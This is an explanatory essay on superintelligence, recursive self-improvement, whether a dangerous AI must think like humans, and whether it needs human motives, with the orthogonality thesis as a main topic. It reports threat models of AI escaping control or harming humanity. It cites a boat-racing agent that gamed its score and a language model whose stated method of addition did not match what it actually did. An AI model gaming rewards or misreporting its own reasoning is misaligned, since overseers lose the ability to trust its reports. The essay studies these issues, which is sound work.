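# Does a superintelligence need human-like thought to be dangerous, and can a system program itself into greater capability?

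## What do "superintelligence" and "intelligence explosion" mean?

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in practically all intellectual work, however it works inside. No such system exists. An intelligence explosion is one way superintelligence might arrive. In an explosion, AI helps build better AI, which helps build still better AI, and this loop compresses years of progress into months or less. Either could happen without the other. Superintelligence might come slowly, through decades of ordinary research, and an explosion might stall before producing it. Both ideas are central to arguments about existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or otherwise permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

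### The original argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, sketched the idea in an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He argued that once people have a good enough machine, they can use it to design a better one, and then an "explosion" will follow.

His better-known version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than the people who designed it, and could therefore design a machine better than itself. That machine could design a still better one, and so on. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first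 ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

The word "all" in the definition rules out a machine that is brilliant at chess but hopeless at engineering, so the first step of the argument follows almost directly from the definition. The definition doesn't specify how much better each machine would be than its designer, or how long each round of design would take. The philosopher David Chalmers later rebuilt the argument as explicit premises, which makes those gaps easier to see.

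Good also answered B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television in 1962 that building a machine only as clever as a person would be wasted effort, because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost. He thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

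Good's claim about the last invention holds only if, in his words, the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, and the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) both end the quotation just before this condition. Without it, the passage reads as a claim about ability alone. But Good had treated the machines' aims as a separate matter since the 1959 lecture, where he wrote that the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

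### How the idea travelled

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the name "singularity" for the event. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed for several routes besides a thinking computer: large networks, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge thought that Good had described the essence of the runaway but did not pursue its worst consequence, which is that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

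"Singularity" has since come to mean several things. Chalmers uses it for the explosion that Good described, which he distinguishes from a "speed explosion", in which machines get faster but not necessarily smarter. His illustration comes from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the designers experience time. Once AI systems of human ability do the designing, the first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are. Chalmers says physics would stop the real process at some point, and Yudkowsky later withdrew his endorsement of the estimate. The example still illustrates how doublings can come faster and faster in calendar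 time even if each takes the same amount of thinking.

Yudkowsky's more lasting contribution was the "seed AI", a system that people design from the start to understand, modify and improve itself. He contrasted it with human culture, in which knowledge has accumulated at an accelerating rate for thousands of years while the brains that produce it have stayed much the same. A seed AI's improvements would feed back into the system making them. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, credit him with framing recursive self-improvement this way, as growth in the *capacity* to improve and not just better performance at some task. Yudkowsky expected human programmers to do nearly all the work in the early stages, because a weak system would understand only small pieces of itself.

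The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined these ideas for a much wider readership in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how such a system might arise, how fast, and whether anyone could control it.

### Defining intelligence by what it does

Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain of interest. Chalmers also measures intelligence wholly by behaviour and the disposition to behave. This lets him set aside the dispute over whether a machine could copy all human behaviour and still lack understanding or consciousness, as some philosophers hold. He argues that a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way. To count as superintelligent, he says, a system must be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

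Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, had already turned the behavioural idea into mathematics in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Intelligence, in their informal definition, is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is a weighted sum over every computable environment μ that gives the agent a bounded total reward:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

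Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces the environment, so simpler environments count for more, though every environment counts. An agent that does well almost everywhere scores much higher than one that excels at a single game and fails elsewhere.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Υ is therefore more useful as a definition of intelligence than as a test. Someone might also doubt that one number can capture intelligence, a question Chalmers acknowledges but postpones. The formula is relevant here because it has no term for how the agent computes its actions or what it feels. The agent's goals come from outside, as rewards, and could be any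 goals.

Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could outperform people. Speed superintelligence does whatever a human mind can do, only much faster. His example is a detailed simulation of a human brain on fast hardware. Running at ten thousand times the normal speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Collective superintelligence comes from organising many lesser minds so that together they far outperform any existing group. Bostrom imagines an Earth with a million times the population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, that planet would have about 700,000 of them at once.

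Quality superintelligence is harder to picture, because it means thinking better rather than faster or in greater numbers. Bostrom illustrates it with the gap between humans and other animals. Two decades earlier, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand years of doggy living, would produce a single human insight. He suspected that most speculation about superintelligence pictured a fast human, and that a stranger kind of mind mattered more. Bostrom argues that a system with any one of the three forms of superintelligence could, given time, develop the technology for the other two.

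None of these definitions includes power. Philosophical Disquisitions raises the possibility that a system could be extremely intelligent but unable to act in the real world. People disagree about whether high intelligence would bring that power.

### Three things people mean by "human-like thought"

When someone says that a machine does not "really think like us", the remark can have at least three meanings, and they come apart.

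It may concern **processing**, meaning whether the machine handles information as a human brain does, with similar kinds of memory, learning and reasoning. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to partly resemble a brain. He thought it would probably use a vast artificial neural network, learn by positive and negative reinforcement, and copy some methods of human recall. He declined to guess the principles of later machines, which other machines would design.

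It may concern **motives**, meaning whether the machine wants what people want or has anything like ambition, fear or spite. Good's worry about docility concerns motives in this sense.

Or it may concern **experience**, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be the machine. Good also asked whether a machine could feel pain, and whether it would be right to dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it became obsolete.

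Processing, motives and experience need separate terms, as a chess program that searches millions of positions a second shows. It beats grandmasters by a method no human could follow, it has no human desire to win, and few people suppose that it enjoys winning. A faithful simulation of a human brain would process information as a human does and would very likely have human motives, but philosophers would still disagree about whether it had experiences. The familiar film plot in which a computer "wakes up" and turns on its makers combines experience with hostile motives. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) object in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this story adds assumptions that the mechanisms of harm do not require. Their objection covers consciousness and hostility, but leaves open how closely a dangerous system's processing would have to resemble a brain's.

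### Editing oneself and building a successor

"Self-improvement" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean self-programming, in which a system changes its own code, its weights (the numbers a neural network acquires in training) or the software around it. It can also mean that an AI helps design and train a successor, while the original stays unchanged.

Good discussed both machines that design better machines and a machine that improves itself. His main argument is about the first. He then mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He thought this difficulty could be overcome, since the machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. Chalmers, in his later *The Singularity: A Reply*, defines an intelligence explosion only as a succession in which each generation of intelligent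 systems creates more intelligent systems in turn.

Recursive self-improvement includes both a program rewriting its own code and AI systems helping to build their successors, and humans can still take part. If engineers and AI systems in a laboratory build a new AI system together, and that system then helps build the next one, this already counts as recursive self-improvement. An objection to one route may not apply to the other. If no program could fully understand itself, that would matter for a program rewriting its own code, but much less for a research team that builds a new model and tests it.

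A system can also change itself without improving. Zhang and colleagues summarise a three-level scale from Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). The lowest level is self-modification, as when a polymorphic computer virus rewrites its own code without necessarily getting better at anything. The second is weak self-improvement, in which a system gets better within a fixed method and the gains shrink, as when software searches automatically for a good neural network design. The third is strong self-improvement, in which a system changes its ability to improve. Only this level produces the self-reinforcing loop that Yudkowsky had in mind.

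### Four claims that travel together

Accounts of AI catastrophe tend to lean on four separate claims:

1. Machines can exceed humans in practically all intellectual work.
2. Such machines need not share human goals. (The stronger claim, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, is the orthogonality thesis.)
3. AI can improve itself, directly or by helping to build its successors.
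4. That improvement accelerates, so that years of progress fit into months or less.

They are easily merged. Good put the first, third and fourth into three sentences and the second into a proviso. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, separate them better, reviewing the evidence for human-level AI, for the explosion and for the danger in turn. But they describe the danger as that of an uncontrolled explosion, so a reader who doubts the explosion might suppose that without one there is no danger.

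The claims depend on each other less than that. The fourth requires the third, since improvement cannot be self-reinforcing if AI contributes nothing to it. The first requires neither, because people could in principle build a superintelligence without AI's help. The second is about goals, not speed.

An engineer at an AI company might accept the first three claims but not expect an intelligence explosion. She expects machines to outdo people at research within her career, sees no reason why they should care about what people care about, and works on a team that already uses AI to write code for its next model. But each advance she has seen required more experiments and more computer chips than the one before. She expects this growing difficulty to offset whatever help the AI gives, so that progress continues at roughly its present pace. She can still think superintelligence dangerous, because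 a system that took thirty years to arrive could have the wrong goals just as surely as one that took thirty weeks, although she expects people would have longer to find out.

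## Must a superintelligence work like a human mind?

The question here is whether a machine must process information as a human brain does to become highly intelligent, leaving aside its motives and experience. If so, people could guess at a superintelligence's strengths and weaknesses from their own. They could also stop worrying about machines with very different designs, which would never become highly capable. Neither conclusion holds if there are other ways to be highly intelligent.

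### Two routes to a human-level machine

Chalmers has two arguments that human-level machines are possible, and only one of them involves copying the brain.

The emulation argument starts from the premise that the brain is a physical system. A computer that simulated the neurons and their connections in enough detail would behave as the brain does. It would process information as a human does because it would be a copy, and its builders wouldn't need to know why it worked. Chalmers thinks it more than likely that scientists will be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He adds a second century for any remaining inner structure and a third for the body and its surroundings, though he admits these are rough guesses.

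According to the evolution argument, variation and selection produced human intelligence without a designer, so people should be able to set up a similar process. Chalmers says this process can produce an intelligent system by "a quite different route" from the history of life. Selection acts on what a system does, so the result need not resemble a brain inside. The engineer Igor Aleksander had argued that nobody could design a machine cleverer than humans without complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers replies that artificial evolution and machine learning don't require that knowledge.

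Chalmers trusts the evolution argument less than the emulation argument, partly because hundreds of millions of years of evolution are far more complex than one brain. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss a selection effect that also weakens the evolution argument. Even if intelligence evolves on only a tiny fraction of planets, everyone who wonders about it lives on one of them, so our own existence is weak evidence that evolving intelligence is easy. Octopuses are better evidence, since their intelligence evolved separately from ours.

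Chalmers relies most on the argument from brain emulation, which shows that human processing would be enough for human-level ability, but not that it is necessary. Current AI development looks more like evolution than emulation, because developers repeatedly adjust a network's weights to improve its outputs and discover only afterwards, if at all, how the network produces them.

### The space of possible minds

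In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman proposed mapping all behaving systems, including animals and machines, by the abilities they have and lack. The map would have many dividing lines, and human minds would occupy one region of it. Sloman objected to drawing a single line between things that have minds, such as people, and things that don't, such as thermostats, and he didn't think a smooth scale was much better.

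In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a huge map of possible mind designs on which all of humanity fits inside one tiny circle. People differ in details but share a basic design because complex mental machinery depends on many genes at once. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation, so the machinery can persist only if nearly everyone carries the genes for it. An engineer designing a mind doesn't face this constraint. In Yudkowsky's view, "AI" refers to almost the whole map outside the circle, so it makes little sense to ask what AIs in general will be like.

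*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes two mistakes with a common root. People see that a mind works and conclude that it must be humanlike, or they see that it isn't humanlike and conclude that it can't work.

Their example of the second mistake is Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. In 1989 he called the idea of losing to a machine ridiculous and said that no program would ever surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination. In 1996 he played IBM's Deep Blue and was stunned when it sacrificed a pawn for long-term positional reasons that he thought no computer could grasp. He won that match but lost the rematch in 1997. Deep Blue had only a crude method of judging a position, but it searched through so many continuations that long-term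 consequences still affected its choice of moves. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that Kasparov had a point about intuition. The best modern chess programs also use a neural network that judges positions at a glance, and they play worse without it.

The size of the map removes the presumption that a capable mind must be humanlike, but it takes further evidence to show that capable minds exist far from the human circle. There are vastly many ways to assemble metal parts, and most of them aren't engines. Similarly, most possible minds might not be highly capable, and those that are might all lie close to the human circle. The map also doesn't show which minds developers will build, and today's developers train their systems on enormous amounts of human writing.

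### Dreyfus, Penrose and Searle

Several philosophers and scientists have argued that machines lack something essential. Some of them deny that a machine could *do* what people do. Others accept that it could, but deny that it would understand anything.

Hubert Dreyfus expected machines without a human sort of life to keep failing at ordinary common sense. He wrote *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) when most AI researchers were trying to capture intelligence in explicit rules and symbols. He argued that a learner driver follows rules but an experienced one simply responds to the road, and that the same is true of conversation and chess. In his view, people develop this skill by living for years with a body, with needs, and among other people. He thought rules couldn't replace it, because a system of rules needs further rules to determine which facts are relevant in a given situation, and those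 rules need others in turn.

The usual reply is that much of this applies only to hand-written rules, since a neural network learns from examples and nobody has to list what is relevant. Dreyfus later considered neural networks too, and doubted that they would generalise as people do without sharing human bodies and needs. Chalmers has an answer to this as well, in his reply to the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen. If a body and a rich environment are essential to intelligence, he argues, engineers can supply them, either by putting the AI in a robot or by simulating the surroundings along with the brain. He allows that Dreyfus may be right about what intelligence needs, but argues that machines can have it.

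Language models are evidence against the stronger claim. They discuss everyday situations competently although they have never had a childhood or ridden a bicycle. A follower of Dreyfus could answer that they get their common sense from the writing of millions of people who have bodies, and we can't tell from the models' competence alone whether that is so. But even if it is, the models still show the competence that Dreyfus expected such machines to lack.

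The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose also denied the ability, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Given any consistent set of formal rules F that a computer could apply and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a true sentence G that F cannot prove. Penrose argued that a human mathematician can nevertheless see that G is true, so her reasoning can't consist in following F. Since F could be any such system, he inferred that her reasoning can't consist in following any program. He concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate.

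The weak point is the claim that she can see that G is true. She can prove only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To go further, she would have to know that F is consistent. She may know this about a small, simple system. But if F fully described her own mathematical thinking, it would be immensely complicated, and she would have no obvious way to check its consistency. She can't simply assume it either, because mathematicians make mistakes.

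The logician Selmer Bringsjord had argued that AI can never reach human level because human thought exceeds anything an ordinary computer can do. Chalmers thinks that such Gödelian arguments fail, and that they would achieve little even if they succeeded. He answers that if brains exploit some non-computable process in nature, engineers could exploit it in an artificial system too. Otherwise, mice, apes and Einstein all lie within the range of ordinary computation, and nothing suggests that Einstein is near the top of that range.

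John Searle's Chinese room, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules, and passes out other shapes, which are answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than this man does, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

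The best-known reply holds that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, rulebook included, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Philosophers continue to disagree about this. The dispute makes little difference to danger, though, because the story assumes from the start that the answers are excellent. If one of them is a working design for a weapon, the weapon works whether or not anything in the room understood it. (Searle later added that a machine without consciousness has no motives, which is a separate claim.)

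### AlphaZero

Evidence can bear on Dreyfus's and Penrose's claims about what machines can do. Chess is a good source of it because people have studied the game for centuries and can measure playing strength precisely. Deep Blue relied on human chess knowledge as well as speed. DeepMind's AlphaZero had no human games to learn from and no human advice on strategy. It started with the rules and random moves, and played against itself. After each round of games, its developers' training procedure adjusted a neural network that suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. AlphaZero then used the network to guide its search through possible future moves.

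AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). It defeated Stockfish, the leading conventional program, which examined about 70 million. AlphaZero was closer to a human player than Stockfish was in that it considered far fewer moves and judged each position better. The same design also mastered shogi and Go. Shogi has around 10⁷¹ possible positions, compared with 10⁴⁷ for chess, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture could play all three games.

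Researchers had already found familiar human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for unfamiliar ones in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025). They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity that helps explain why AlphaZero prefers one sequence of moves to another. They kept only concepts that were both teachable and new. A concept was teachable if examples of it helped a second AI system that didn't yet have it, and new if it carried information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games.

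Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions built around these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions, and tried again. All four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. In one position, most strong players would have continued their kingside attack with a rook capture, but AlphaZero moved its queen to c1 to regroup on the queenside. Schut and colleagues suspect that human players learn early which ideas belong in which kinds of position, and that AlphaZero never acquired those habits.

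The study tested only four people and counted agreement with AlphaZero as success. Still, the result fits neither of the simple views. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength without learning from people, and some of what it learned was new to the world's best players, yet they could pick up part of it from examples. Its weaknesses may be unfamiliar too, since Schut and colleagues mention other research in which small, deliberate changes to a position misled it.

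In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Venkatesh Rao warns against drawing broad conclusions from cases like this. He thinks the idea of "superintelligence" comes from imagining more of a poorly understood human trait, and he objects to treating skill at Go as proof that the idea makes sense. He notes that a printed bus timetable outscores everyone if the measure is "moves ahead". He is right that a board game is a closed world with complete rules, and AlphaZero's success can't show that an unfamiliar kind of mind would do well at science or politics. His complaint about vagueness is weaker against the performance-based definitions of Bostrom and of Legg and Hutter.

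### How a language model adds two numbers

Language models are much more general than AlphaZero and learn from human writing, so one might expect them to have picked up human methods. Developers don't choose a model's methods, so researchers have to look inside the trained model to find out whether it uses human ones.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, influenced which others on the way to an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports their finding that two paths ran in parallel when the model added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path estimated the rough size of the answer, while the other worked out the last digit exactly. If the estimate is in the low or middle nineties and the last digit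 is 5, the answer must be 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which was not the method the tracing had found. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do addition without such a guide.

Machine arithmetic differs from school arithmetic in another way. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, reports that three language models of different designs represent numbers as points along a helix, a corkscrew shape in the network's internal space. One of them, GPT-J, got 80.5 per cent of two-digit additions right.

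These models resemble people in more than their output. People also estimate sums and misdescribe how they think. In experiments on "choice blindness", participants fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped the option they picked for another, and they then explain a choice they never made. So a model whose explanation doesn't match its method is like a person in that respect, even if the method isn't human-like. The same tracing work also found steps that a person would recognise. When the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first activated features for Texas. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

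Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of the results may be artifacts of the tools. The evidence on addition is good enough to show that the model's explanation was wrong, but it only partly shows what the model did instead.

### A workspace inside language models

The strongest evidence of resemblance came in July 2026 and draws on global workspace theory, a theory about the human brain. According to this theory, most of the brain's work happens in specialised systems that run automatically and in parallel, such as those that recognise faces or keep the body upright. A small amount of information enters a shared "workspace", where many other systems can read it. People can talk about what is in the workspace, hold it in mind and reason with it.

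Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked whether Anthropic's models have anything similar. They began with the fact that people can put the contents of their workspace into words. As a language model processes text, it holds a long list of numbers for each position in the text, and its layers update that list one after another. Write h_ℓ,t for the list at layer ℓ and position t. The researchers measured how a small change in that list affects the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones:

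J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand prompts so that the result reflects what the model is generally ready to mention rather than what a single prompt calls for. Combining J_ℓ with the model's final step, which turns numbers into words, gives a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. They call the result the J-space. Typically only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once, and together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal activity.

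Much of the model's reasoning happens in this small part. In one test, the researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the J-space, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" there, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps like this produced the matching new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

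Those figures don't rule out that the same concept is just as influential elsewhere in the network. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues identified the intermediate concepts by another method and split each into the part inside the J-space and the part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the much larger outside part. The second figure fell to 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the concept from getting back into the J-space.

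They also found a division between deliberate and automatic work. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Suppressing the most active contents of the J-space had a similar but broader effect. Under the heaviest suppression, the model's multi-step reasoning fell to almost nothing, but it could still judge the sentiment of a text or answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its performance on arithmetic problems held up much better when it could write out its steps, presumably because the written steps then served some of the workspace's function.

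Anthropic published invited comments from outside experts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the brain theory, call the finding a landmark but list differences between the model and the brain. The brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity between regions, whereas these models pass information forward through their layers and loop only by producing more text. Human working memory holds three or four items, while the model's 25 directions, which overlap in meaning, represent around six separate ideas according to later analysis. The model also has no body and no lasting memory of its own past.

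Other contributors are more cautious about the workspace. Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI, accept that the models have a privileged set of representations but aren't convinced that these form a unified system. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a different company. He is persuaded that the models have a kind of working memory but takes no strong position on how closely it matches the brain's.

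Dehaene and Naccache also suggest that a global workspace may be a universal solution that both brains and machines arrive at when they have to chain steps of reasoning and reuse the results. This is the best available reason for thinking that a superintelligence would have to work somewhat like a human mind, but the evidence is limited. The models studied all have broadly the same architecture and learned from human text, so the resemblance might come from their training rather than from a general requirement of intelligence. Suppressing the J-space shows that these models need it for multi-step reasoning, but a machine with a different design might not.

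Nanda's explanation for the working memory makes it look less distinctively human. A network that solves a problem in several steps has to store the intermediate results, and a common format helps when many parts of the network use the same result. He compares this to well-organised computer code. If he is right, a superintelligence would probably share this feature with people, but also with much ordinary software. It could still add numbers by a method that nobody learned at school, and find chess plans that grandmasters had missed.

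## Does a machine need human motives to be dangerous?

A common objection to the idea of dangerous AI is that a machine has no reason to hurt anyone. People seize power and start wars because they are greedy, frightened, proud or cruel. A computer is none of these things, so however clever it became, it would not want to dominate its builders. Some of these critics think only conscious beings have motives. Others think humans got their motives from evolution, which machines haven't been through.

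### Searle, Pinker and LeCun

In *What Your Computer Can't Know* (2014), his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, John Searle argued that a computer that merely runs a program can't set out by itself to destroy humanity. In his view, it would have to really want to, and it can't really want anything because it isn't conscious. He had already used the Chinese room to argue that running a program isn't enough for understanding. He accepted that an unconscious computer can fly an aeroplane, and that machines could still be dangerous because a person could program robots to kill everyone in sight.

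In 2015, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of attaining a goal, and that the goal itself comes from somewhere else. Natural selection gave humans a desire for dominance along with their intelligence, he wrote, and people who fear AI are projecting an "alpha-male psychology" onto machines. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly argued that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do, and that AI never had to evolve a survival instinct.

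Searle's argument is the easier one to answer. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, says Searle has things backwards, because the danger of an AI system lies in its behaviour. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) makes the same point using one of Searle's own examples. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is a party to this dispute and has long argued that superintelligence would be dangerous. Searle held that Deep Blue never literally played chess against Kasparov, because it wasn't conscious. MIRI asks the reader to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls a knight that can crush people. Anyone in that position would care which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at bringing them about, not whether it counts as a chess player.

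This suggests a minimal definition of a goal, which is enough for the arguments below. A system has a goal if it reliably picks actions that lead to a certain outcome, and picks different actions when circumstances change. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, borrows the example of a heat-seeking missile, which needs no emotions to correct its course when the target turns. Torres also mentions a bulldozer with its throttle wedged open, but this is a weaker comparison because the bulldozer won't steer around a ditch in its path.

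Software has already caused harm without malice on a small scale. In 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm 440 million dollars. But the software did nothing to stop anyone from switching it off, and a critic could fairly say that this separates an expensive bug from a catastrophe. Pinker and LeCun can accept everything said so far about unconscious goals and still ask why any machine would have a goal that brings it into conflict with people.

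The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives part of the answer in a passage that MIRI quotes. Suppose the objective that designers give a system mentions only some of the features of the world it can affect. To get the best score, the system will often push the other features to extreme values, because even a small gain in score outweighs any loss in something the objective leaves out. A program that plans delivery routes purely for speed will leave drivers no time to sleep unless its objective or constraints include sleep, even though it has no wish to harm them.

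### The orthogonality thesis

Pinker's premise that goals come from outside intelligence is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom uses to argue for the opposite conclusion. The thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi for ever, and making as many paperclips as possible.

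The main argument for the thesis is that a search for good plans works the same way whatever the plans are for. For example, if a programmer reverses the sign of a chess program's scoring function, the same search that found winning moves will now find the surest way to lose, and the program will be as skilful as before.

Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system couldn't store a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. He also says that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be very hard in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers can easily mistake the claim that very few pairings are impossible for the claim that all pairings are about equally likely. The argument about search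 supports only the first claim, so it shows that intelligence alone won't make a machine safe, but not that a dangerous machine is probable.

The thesis has roots in the work of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. Learning new facts can change what someone wants as a means to an end. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man who wants a gin and tonic learns that his glass holds petrol. He no longer wants to drink from it, but he still wants a gin and tonic. If Hume was right, a machine could learn everything there is to know and change its methods without changing its final goals.

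Followers of Immanuel Kant often disagree. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* describes a version of their view in which some things are worth wanting and others aren't, and the desires of rational beings would eventually converge as they learned more. On this view, a superintelligent paperclip maker would come to see that paperclips don't deserve so much effort.

Bostrom replies that his thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves, the agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this indifference irrational, but the man could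 still be a superb planner and use that skill to schedule all his operations for Tuesdays.

Moral realists have a more specific argument, which Dung sets out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* as a combination of three views: there are objective moral truths (moral realism), a sufficiently intelligent being could discover them, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism). Together these appear to guarantee that a superintelligence would have at least some motivation to behave well. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent internalism, although realists are less likely than others to be internalists.

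Dung thinks this misreads internalism, which he takes to be a view about what counts as a moral judgement. A strict internalist can accept that a professor might write excellent papers on ethics and be completely unmoved by them, but would deny that the professor is making genuine moral judgements. She would have to say the same about a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, but this would not make the superintelligence any less dangerous.

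The philosopher Peter Railton's doubt is harder to settle because it is partly empirical. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, and he cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If so, a system might acquire moral sensitivity as it becomes highly capable. Dung answers that a system could understand morality perfectly and still not care about it. This protects the orthogonality thesis but doesn't fully answer Railton, since systems that understand morality might usually care about it even if they don't have to.

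Dung then turns to how developers train current systems. In reinforcement learning, a training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, and developers can choose nearly any score. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game, with in-game points as the score. It learned to steer in circles and collect points indefinitely instead of finishing the race. So a system can become skilled at pursuing a pointless objective, at least in a video game. Dung leaves open whether the same holds for the much broader skills of a superintelligence.

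Oxford University Press warns that even if all rational minds shared the same values, humans might not matter much by those values. Bostrom has considered the case in which true morality requires only creating as much pleasure as possible. A perfectly moral superintelligence might then rebuild humans into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

### Why different goals lead to similar means

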